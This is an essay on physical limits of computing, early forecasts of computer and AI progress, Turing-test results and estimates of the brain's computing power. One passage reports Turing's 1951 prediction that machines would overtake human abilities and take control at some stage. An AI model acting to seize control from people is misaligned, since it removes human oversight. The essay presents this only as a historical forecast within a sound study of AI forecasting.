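Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how fast a computer of one kilogram could run if its makers had complete control over its matter. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state, and each logical operation is such a change. This gives a maximum rate:

operations per second = 2 × E ÷ (π × ħ)

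Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. The energy in one kilogram is its mass times the square of the speed of light, or 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Adding processors doesn't raise the limit, because sharing the energy among a thousand logic gates makes each of them run a thousand times more slowly.

To use all that energy, the computer would have to turn its whole mass into radiation at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, getting rid of the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun puts out, from a box of one litre. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stays ordinary, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10^40 operations a second. The trend since 1945 would reach the higher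 limit as follows:

1. 5.4 × 10^50 ÷ 2.2 × 10^18 ≈ 2.5 × 10^32.
2. ln(2.5 × 10^32) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 108 doublings.
3. 108 × 1.67 years ≈ 180 years.

That would be around the year 2206. For ordinary matter it would take about 120 years. These dates may be too late, because a FLOP takes many of Lloyd's elementary operations, or too early, because LineShine weighs far more than a kilogram and a heavier machine has a higher limit. At the slower pace of the fastest supercomputers since 2020, a doubling every 2.6 years, the 108 doublings would take 280 years. Lloyd's own extrapolation, which started from the laptops of his time, gave 250 years. He thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last so long, and called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

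The limit is open to revision. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity and puts the maximum a thousand times lower for work divided among many parts, and a billion times lower for work that must be done in sequence. The thousandfold reduction removes only ten doublings, which shortens the 180 years by 17.

The laws of physics therefore allow exponential growth to continue for longer than electronic computers have existed, but it must eventually end. Even that much growth would not help the courier very much. If a computer running at Lloyd's limit tested one division with every operation, it could test every division of 184 parcels in a day. If it had started at the Big Bang, it could by now have done the same for 227 parcels.

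### Why engineers can't steer by these limits

Markov, a chip-design researcher, reviewed dozens of limits on computing to see how closely each one constrains real machines. He judged results like Lloyd's too loose to constrain any practical computer. When he wrote, the industry's roadmap projected that Moore's law would last only another 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons. Long before designers reach the limits set by quantum mechanics, they have to deal with insulating layers a few atoms thick, wires that carry signals more slowly as they get thinner, and the cost of factories.

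The nearer limits, however, often rest on an assumption that someone can drop, and Markov remarks that "some limits are formulated to be broken". Chip makers, for example, print circuits with light. According to a formula from nineteenth-century optics, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not produce features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chip makers still used it to print much finer ones, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

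Engineers have also been too optimistic. The chip industry's roadmap once forecast processors running at 10 gigahertz, but that generation of chips ran at 3 to 4. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing forecast 50 quantum bits by 2012. Markov attributes these errors to forecasters assuming solutions that no one had yet developed and overlooking important limits.

He does find one fundamental limit that is reasonably tight, from a short 1988 paper by David Fisher. It limits the gain from adding processors, the source of most of the growth since ENIAC. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 19 centimetres in one tick of LineShine's clock. In t steps, a processor can therefore receive results only from others within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions, about t³ processors fit within that distance, and each can do at most t steps of work, for a total of about t⁴. A calculation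 that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least about a thousand steps, the fourth root of a trillion, however many processors share it. On a flat chip, the same reasoning gives the cube root, or ten thousand steps. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only the scale.

### Whether any known limit lies below human ability

No one has proved a limit that would keep computers below human ability. The brain already works within the physical limits on energy, speed and signalling. Undecidable and exponential problems are as hard for a person as for a machine. Turing modelled his 1936 machines on a human clerk following fixed rules with pencil and paper, and no one has shown that people can reliably solve problems that those machines can't. If the Lucas–Penrose argument were sound, it would establish a limit that applies to computers but not to people.

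Some tasks have a ceiling that humans can reach. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than an attentive child who never loses. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) cites a similar argument about draughts, that once someone has worked out perfect play, nobody can improve on it. If a large share of human work were like this, machines could equal us but not outstrip us by much. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving goals in general, and he knows of no good argument that they are, but he "cannot rule it out". Chess and Go support his doubt, since the best human players turned out to be well short of what was possible.

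So A is wrong about the outermost limits, some of which we know to several decimal places, but right about most of the limits in between. We don't know whether P equals NP, how large a reliable quantum computer can get, or what will replace the transistor. Markov adds that nobody has yet been able to formulate a fundamental limit on the effort of developing software. This bears directly on B, because even if some program could outperform humans, no theorem gives how much work it would take to find it.

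## Predictions made from the early computers, and how they turned out

In 1950 nobody could calculate how much work it would take to write a program that matched a person, and that is still true. Computer pioneers made forecasts anyway between 1945 and 1972. Enough time has passed to check them, and the results show how much well-informed people could infer from the first machines.

### Turing's fifty years

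In 1950 Alan Turing made a forecast about the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. He expected that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer with a store of about 10^9 binary digits play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. The forecast specified a memory size, a date and a pass mark, and Turing was more accurate about some of these than others.

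Turing's prediction about memory came true on time. A store of 10^9 binary digits is 125 megabytes, and a typical new home computer in 2000 had 64 or 128 megabytes of main memory. Its hard disk held 10 gigabytes or more, at least 80 times Turing's figure. The disk may be the fairer comparison, because the Manchester computer of 1950 kept about 94 per cent of its digits on magnetic tracks and the rest in fast electronic tubes.

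But Turing meant 10^9 bits as an estimate of what the game would need, and that estimate seems to have been far too low. One program that has since passed, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or 6,500 times his estimate. Someone may yet find a much smaller program that passes, but in 2000 well over a hundred million computers had as much memory as Turing thought necessary, and nobody had a program that could use it to play the game well.

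Near the end of the paper, Turing also estimated the labour of programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write 10^9 digits, provided they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, and proposed building a machine that could learn as a child does and then teaching it. Language models do get their abilities from training rather than from hand-written rules, so he chose a promising approach decades before anyone could make it work.

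The best evidence on the pass mark comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose results first circulated in 2025. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. Nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Some were undergraduates at the university, and others came from a website that pays people to join research studies. In some games the researchers gave the model a "persona", a prompt to adopt a particular human character and writing style.

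| System | Interrogators who picked it as the human | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Turing allowed interrogators to be right 70 per cent of the time, so GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass even without a persona. That standard is low, since an interrogator who guesses is right half the time. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, missed it by only seven points. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, which required people to pick the machine as the human at least half the time, and report that three systems met it with suitable prompts. Models also passed in a separate experiment with fifteen-minute conversations.

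If that was the first real pass, Turing's date was about 25 years too early. A possible earlier pass came in 2014, when the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot had fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations. That result literally meets his threshold, but the chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and limited knowledge. Whichever result counts, Turing's estimate of fifty years was good by the standards of this field.

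Turing was less hopeful about harder versions of the game. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least a hundred years.

Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, told UC San Diego that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that he doubted Turing had this in mind. He is probably right that the test now measures resemblance to humans more than intelligence. But Turing did consider mistakes, and wrote that a machine playing the game would deliberately put errors into its arithmetic. In his sample conversation, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

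Turing discussed machines overtaking people separately, in a talk of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He predicted that once machine thinking had started, it would soon overtake our "feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he expected them to take control "at some stage". He committed himself to a date only for the imitation and gave none for the start of machine thinking, although people often quote the talk as a forecast that machines would overtake us soon.

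### Three computers for Britain

Most early forecasts underestimated how many computers there would be, how small they would become and how many uses they would have, although some of the best-known examples have poor sources.

Around 1950, Vivian Bowden, whose job was to sell computers for the engineering firm Ferranti, asked the physicist Douglas Hartree for advice. Hartree knew more about large calculations than almost anyone in Britain. Bowden recalled about twenty years later that Hartree had told him the three machines then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Bowden's account is firsthand, but the story may have become exaggerated in his memory.

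Hartree's opinion was sensible if demand for calculation stayed the same, because each of those machines could do the work of a large staff using desk calculators. But demand grew because the price fell. William Nordhaus estimated that a million computations cost $25.70 in the 1940s. At that price, the billion computations that a phone now does in a second or less would have cost over $25,000, so nobody in 1950 had a reason to list uses for them.

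Howard Aiken designed the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator of 1944. In 1956 he wrote that if a machine for solving differential equations and a machine for making out department-store bills turned out to have the same basic logic, he would regard this as "the most amazing coincidence". By then, the catering company J. Lyons had been doing its bakery accounts for five years on LEO, a computer whose design it adapted from a scientific computer at Cambridge.

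This was not a coincidence, because a universal machine can do both jobs with different programs, as Turing had explained six years before. Aiken's mistake was about what kind of machine a computer is, so better data on the growth of computing would not have corrected it.

In March 1949, *Popular Mechanics* noted that ENIAC had 18,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 30 tons, and suggested that future computers might have only 1,000 tubes and perhaps weigh only 1½ tons. The magazine gets mocked for this prediction, which is usually quoted without the comparison to ENIAC. A twentyfold reduction in weight was a bold forecast, but it was still too cautious. The Bendix G-15, which went on sale in 1956, used about 450 tubes and weighed less than half a ton.

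The most famous remark is that there is a world market for maybe five computers. Gordon Bell, in the talk that Burke introduced, credited it to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, and dated it to 1943, but gave no source. No one has found a record of it from that year. IBM says people have garbled something Watson's son told shareholders in 1953. Salesmen had toured the country with plans for a new model, the IBM 701, expecting five orders, and had come back with 18. In this version, IBM still underestimated its market, but only for one expensive product on one sales trip, and by a factor of less than four.

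Hartree and Aiken judged future computers by the cost and uses of the ones they knew, a habit Turing called scientific induction.

### Thinking machines within a generation

The people who wrote the first AI programs made the opposite mistake. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem, and write music of aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Simon was still standing by his forecast three years before the deadline, when Burck (1964) reported on the field for *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?*

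Simon had some grounds for confidence. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had produced a program that found its own proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic. At least one proof was shorter and more elegant than the original. Computers were doing less well at chess. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts program consistently beat him, told Burck that no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice.

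IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, forty years after Simon forecast that a computer would win the title within ten. His forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem took about as long to come true, if the Robbins conjecture counts. A program at Argonne National Laboratory proved this statement about algebra in 1996, after mathematicians had tried and failed for sixty years. But the program did not discover the conjecture, and few mathematicians would call it very important.

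Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people who quote this are too harsh on Simon, because in the same passage he expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can keep it even in jobs that machines are able to do. The context therefore makes Simon's forecast about employment much milder but barely weakens his claim about what machines would be able to do.

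I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, kept revising his dates:

- In 1959 he gave twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for "a really useful artificial brain". That means 1972 to 1989.
- In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that could design better machines, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.
- In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person, would exist by the end of the century.
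- In 1970 he put the ultraintelligent machine at about 1994, give or take ten years.

His targets differ a little, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Still, his central date was 20 years away in his first forecast and 24 years away eleven years later. No machine had met his definition by 2004, the end of his last range.

In 1962, Good argued that because evolution needed billions of years to produce animals and only the last million to produce humans, the hard part must be building a machine with the "latent intelligence of a small lizard". A baby Newton would then cost many times more to build, he thought, but would not need a very different idea. This is one of the few early forecasts that includes an argument for premise 5, the assumption that a few decades of progress are enough to pass human ability. But progress has not followed the order Good expected. Machines beat chess grandmasters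 and imitated people in conversation while engineers were still struggling to build robots that could cross rough ground as reliably as a lizard.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, expected that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1964 he told Burck that computers would be smarter than men in many ways within thirty years, and that in ten years "we may have something with which we can carry on a reasonable conversation". He added that this might take five years with hard work, or might never happen if researchers loafed. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

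In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser, who checked the story, found good reasons to distrust Darrach. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach had interviewed, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that a robot named Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions, although it could then barely get along a straight corridor.

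The date is also suspicious, because Minsky had said thirty years in 1964 and a generation in 1967, so three to eight years would have been an abrupt change of mind. His own later account is not much better evidence. He said in the 1990s that he had agreed with John McCarthy's joke that it would take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no trace of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Minsky's 1967 forecast, which he published himself, shows his optimism without the one in *Life*.

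### The people nobody quotes

Simon, Good and Minsky don't represent everyone in the field. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. One question asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level:

| Answer | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | by 1992 |
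| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) More than half of the respondents chose a date by which no such system had appeared. But the largest group expected to wait more than fifty years, and only about a quarter agreed with a schedule like Simon's or Good's. The question didn't measure confidence, so someone who thought human-level machines might well never come would have given the same answer as someone who expected them in 2025.

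Some leading researchers had been cautious in the 1960s as well. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not be able to do much military thinking alone until 1980. That left about fifteen years for people and computers to think together, though Licklider added that it might be ten years or 500.

Claude Shannon's forecasts have lasted best. Muehlhauser reprints what he said in 1961 and 1963:

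- Engineers were "almost certain" to shrink circuits within a decade as much as the transistor had shrunk the vacuum-tube machines. They did, by putting whole circuits on one chip.
- Really good translation would require a program with some notion of meaning, which might take "some time and significant innovation".
- Simulated networks of nerve cells had a long-range future, but he expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two. They took about five.
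- The question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

Shannon had no better data than Simon, but he thought harder about universality. He pointed out that a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate a brain, with two "strings" attached. The imitation may be extremely slow, and someone must first describe exactly what the machine is to imitate, which nobody could do for a brain. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages efficiently might take a different type of computer, which might be very difficult to design. If someone solved that problem within a few years, he expected the hardware to be ready. An observer in 1961 could therefore have reached a sound view from the early machines, though Shannon gave no date for when computers would do these tasks efficiently.

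Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied such forecasts more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took the 95 predictions that gave a timetable from a collection of 257 made about AI since 1950, and reduced each one to a single year for human-level AI. More than a third of these forecasts put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the common suspicion that forecasters pick dates just within their own life expectancy.

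A gap that stays at about twenty years is a bad sign, since forecasters in 1960 and in 2010 can't both be right. The similarity between the forecasts of experts and those of others is harder to interpret. It may mean that expertise doesn't help, or that journalists and novelists got their dates from experts.

Muehlhauser worked differently. He read histories of the field and traced quotations to their original sources, so that he could see what the speakers had meant. He also sorted a later version of the same collection, by then down to 65 forecasts, according to who had made them:

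- 5 came from the first AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s.
- 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.
- 19 came from everyone else. (He prints 29, but the total requires 19.)

So the collection's statistical evidence of early optimism consists of five forecasts. The people who gathered the collection had links with the futurists and with the website that published most of the interviews, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts would have found different forecasts. He found several that the collection lacks. Most early papers on AI contained no forecast, perhaps because doubtful researchers saw no reason to write one.

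Muehlhauser concludes that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though it was less extreme than people often claim, and that most researchers had become wary by the mid-1970s. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. He found only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all calculated from estimates of the brain's computing power. He therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

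People tend to remember striking quotations, both pessimistic and optimistic. The forecasts of five computers and of three to eight years are probably the two best known from this period, but they have the weakest sources, and the better-documented version of each is less extreme. A reader who knew only the famous lines would think early forecasters were worse than they were.

### Hardware and software

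In 1997 Bell and Gray concluded that Bell's own forecasts had tended to be too optimistic about software and too conservative about hardware.

Speech recognition is Bell's main example of software. In 1960, after a year of work on it, he expected it to arrive by 1980. Looking back in the talk that Burke introduced, he called it a forty-year problem and said that he was usually optimistic "by a factor of two". Other people's forecasts of what computers would do fit the same pattern, and several missed by more:

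| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators right at most 70% of the time | 50 | 64 to 75 |
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 | 40 |
| Bell, 1960: speech recognition | 20 | about 40 |
| Minsky, 1964: a reasonable conversation | 10 | about 58 |
| Samuel, 1964: businessmen discuss problems with a computer almost as with an employee | 20 | about 58 |

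The last two rows count ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as the first program that clearly qualifies. Burck presents Samuel as a moderate who thought his colleagues were exaggerating. The table makes the forecasters look better than their full record would, because it leaves out predictions, such as Good's, that haven't yet come true.

In a 1972 talk, Bell predicted that chips would improve for six more years and then level off. He later explained that an engineer on a three-year product cycle can't see past the next two products. A panel advising the United States Navy in 1969 was similarly cautious. It forecast that large memories would reach about four megabytes over the next fifteen years, but the Cray-1 supercomputer had eight in 1976. The panel also expected punched-card readers to peak at 1,500 cards a minute in 1974, when faster ones were already on sale.

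Bell and Gray's own example supports the rule less well. In 1975 Bell forecast that a shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, which then cost $1 million, would sell for $8,000 in 1997. That is a 125-fold fall in 22 years, or a halving of the price every 3.2 years, and they report that the forecast was accurate. But Bell misjudged the market, because he did not foresee that mass production would let manufacturers sell 100 million personal computers a year.

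Some hardware forecasts were also too hopeful. Bell had predicted that a multiprocessor (a machine whose processors share one memory) with a thousand nodes would be available by 1989, but by his account it did not arrive until 1996. Machines with a thousand or more processors, each with its own memory, were already on sale in the 1980s. In the same talk, he recalled that a senior AT&T engineer had expected ISDN, a digital telephone network, to be everywhere by 1985, and he remarked that network capacity always comes more slowly than anyone predicts. Both forecasts depended on more than better components, because engineers had to make a thousand processors work with one memory, and a network needs companies and customers to adopt it together.

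So a narrower rule fits the record better. Forecasters underestimated how far engineers would improve a component they already knew how to make, and overestimated how soon people would make many parts work together or find a method nobody yet had. The evidence is thin, because much of it comes from Bell's memories of his own career, but it agrees with Shannon's reasoning and with the three parts of Turing's forecast.

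This counts against premise 5 more than against premise 4, the assumption that progress continues at its past pace. Simon and Minsky misjudged what machines of a given power could do with the methods of the time. Disappointing hardware doesn't explain their errors, since computing power kept growing very quickly in every decade after their predictions. A perfect forecast of computing power in 1960 would not have corrected their mistake, and might have made them more confident.

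Bell also advised betting against optimists in the short term, arguing that people who don't have to build a thing underestimate the obstacles. The early AI forecasts don't support that explanation very well, since Simon was writing the programs himself and Bell had just spent a year working on speech.

A forecast's accuracy may depend more on how close a working version already was. When Bell and Gray reported in March 1997 that everyone foresaw a useful speech typewriter by the end of the century, a company called Dragon was about to sell one. They also reported that many people expected spoken translation by 2010, and Google put an experimental version on phones in January 2011. Both forecasts were about software, and both were nearly right. Researchers in 1997 already had systems that took dictation in limited fields such as medical reports, and needed to make them better and cheaper.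 Minsky in 1964 had only programs that could answer questions about subjects such as baseball results and family trees.

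## Comparing computers with the human brain

Nobody can count the steps in a program that nobody has written, but people can count the cells in a brain. That gives forecasters a simple method:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to match the brain.
2. Extend the trend in computing power until a machine reaches that number.
3. Read off the year, which is the date of hardware parity.

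Even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the forecast by only a few years. Computers' power has doubled every 1.67 years on average since 1945, and at that pace it grows tenfold in about five and a half years. If a forecaster underestimates the brain's computing power by a factor of ten, the predicted date for computers to match it will be about five and a half years too early.

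### Counting synapses

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Most estimates put 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on each neuron, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 altogether. A spike that arrives at a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse. A computer can imitate this with one addition. If each synapse receives between 1 and 10 spikes a second, the sum is:

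- Low: 10^14 synapses × 1 spike a second = 10^14 operations a second.
- High: 10^15 synapses × 10 spikes a second = 10^16 operations a second.

The average spike rate is hard to measure because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) assumed about 100 spikes a second, each carrying five bits of information, and estimated that the brain performs 10^17 operations a second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks 100 is far too high because of the energy that spikes use. He cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average only 0.16 spikes a second. At 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

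Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which lowers the result to between 10^13 and 10^15. He then allows for as many as 100 operations per spike, because counting each spike as a single addition leaves out learning and much of the brain's chemistry. His final range is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

### Scaling up from the retina

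Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from a piece of the nervous system whose job he could program. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before it passes signals to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calculated as follows:

1. The retina checks about a million points of the image ten times a second, so it makes 10 million detections a second.
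2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second for the whole retina.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it is worth about 10^14 instructions a second.

The second step draws on years of experience with working robot vision programs, evidence that estimates based on synapse counts lack. The third step, which scales from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is much weaker. If Moravec had used the number of neurons instead, he would have multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000. Using the number of synapses, he would have multiplied by up to a million. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain simulation, objected to using volume because the retina and the brain differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec answered that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

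The retina also does more than find edges and movement. Two research groups have trained neural networks (programs built from many simple, connected units) to predict the signals that real retinas send. Carlsmith estimates that doing this for a whole human retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. He gives this estimate little weight because the networks may be far larger than necessary.

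Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Deep Blue, which was nearly equal to Kasparov, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer doing 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed, one third would have sounded plausible too. The chess match therefore supports his estimate very little.

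### How far off the estimates could be

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. The millionfold gap between these figures fairly reflects the limits of what neuroscientists know.

Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also describes a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a simple microprocessor, the 6502. They could observe and change anything in it, but the methods still failed to reveal how it processed information.

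Experts also disagree about how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. One group needed a network doing about 10 million operations per millisecond to reproduce a detailed model of a single neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to:

10^7 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 10^21 FLOP/s

Simpler models of a neuron need only 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Nobody has shown which kind of model is good enough.

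The brain's energy supply suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Under Landauer's principle, a system running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP to replace each bit erasure, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Carlsmith considers that likely but not certain, because the brain may not work in anything like FLOPs.

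All these figures estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks you would need to replace a steel bridge. You might find a number that would certainly be enough without learning the smallest number that would.

### The forecasts and the dates of parity

Moravec made this kind of forecast for thirty years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he estimated that the brain was a million times as powerful as computers and thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. The computers available to AI researchers then ran about a million instructions a second, so matching the brain would take about 10^12 instructions a second.

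Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) traces how his views changed. In the 1980s he first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. (Carlsmith credits him with 10^14 for the same book.) In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he kept that figure and expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. In thirty years his estimate rose a hundredfold, and his date for human equivalence moved about half a century later. The larger figure explains only about a decade of that delay. He had also given up hope that a government would pay for a giant machine, so he was waiting for cheap ones.

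In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 trillion connections that each perform 200. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2020. Bell and Gray took a figure of 10^15 from the technologist Peter Cochrane and thought that computers could match it by 2047. Their date is so late partly because they had in mind small assistants that people would wear.

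In his 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber relied on "frequent estimates" that some computers would match brains in raw power by 2015, but gave no figure for that power. He also expected single machines to approach the combined power of all human brains between 2030 and 2040. This doesn't quite follow from his own growth rate of a thousandfold per decade. At that rate, machines that matched one brain in 2015 would take another 33 years, until 2048, to match all 8 billion or so.

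The fourth column of this table gives the year in which the fastest machine on the TOP500 passed each figure:

| Forecast | Brain, operations a second | Supercomputer expected | Supercomputer arrived | Small or cheap computer expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 | about 1988 | 1997 | |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | | 2002 | 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 |
| Bell and Gray, 1997 | 10^15 | | 2008 | 2047 |
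| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | about 2008 | 2005 | 2020s, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | about 2010 | 2013 | about 2020, for $1,000 |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | none given | by 2015 | 2008, if 10^15 is right | |

Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico, passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. Frontier was the first on the TOP500 list to pass 10^18, in 2022. Two Chinese machines reportedly did so a year earlier, but their owners submitted no results. If matching the human brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, the fastest supercomputer reached parity between 2002 and 2018.

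Apart from Moravec's first attempt, the forecasts for supercomputers were right to within about three years. The record for cheap computers is more mixed. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, does about 2 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That meets Moravec's forecast on time, if a graphics card counts as a computer, but it is about a hundredth of what Kurzweil expected by 2020. A single H100 processor has reached Bell and Gray's 10^15 operations a second on short numbers, about 25 years early, but it draws 700 watts and is not wearable.

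None of these machines had human-level ability. Roadrunner simulated nuclear weapons, and no program its owners could have run on it in 2008 would have held a reasonable conversation. Moravec had expected supercomputers to make little difference. In 1998 he asked why anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. Kurzweil also did not expect human-level machines until 2029, long after parity.

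Moravec's forecasts for simpler minds are a better test, because they concerned machines that researchers could afford. In 2008 he expected that by 2010 a robot with a lizard's mind, running at 20 billion instructions a second, would vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish. A few desktop computers were already more than twice that fast. Nobody was selling such a robot in 2010, so hardware that matched a lizard's brain wasn't enough either.

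### Why ability didn't arrive with parity

The usual explanation is that nobody had the software. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, consists of 175 billion adjustable numbers and needs about 350 billion operations for each word or piece of a word. At five pieces a second, a brisk speaking pace, that is less than 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Roadrunner could have kept up hundreds of such conversations at once in 2008 if its programmers had known the right values for those numbers.

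Finding those numbers took OpenAI about 3.1 × 10^23 operations of training. On Roadrunner the sum would have been:

3.1 × 10^23 ÷ 10^15 = 3.1 × 10^8 seconds, or nearly ten years

So computers reached hardware parity for running a program long before anyone could have afforded to train it. Carlsmith's other example is an image-recognition system that takes about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and took a billion times as many to train. This is why Ajeya Cotra's later forecast, which used Carlsmith's review as an input, is about training. GPT-3 fell well short of a human, but it shows how badly a comparison of running speeds can mislead. Researchers in 2008 also lacked GPT-3's network design, which others invented in 2017.

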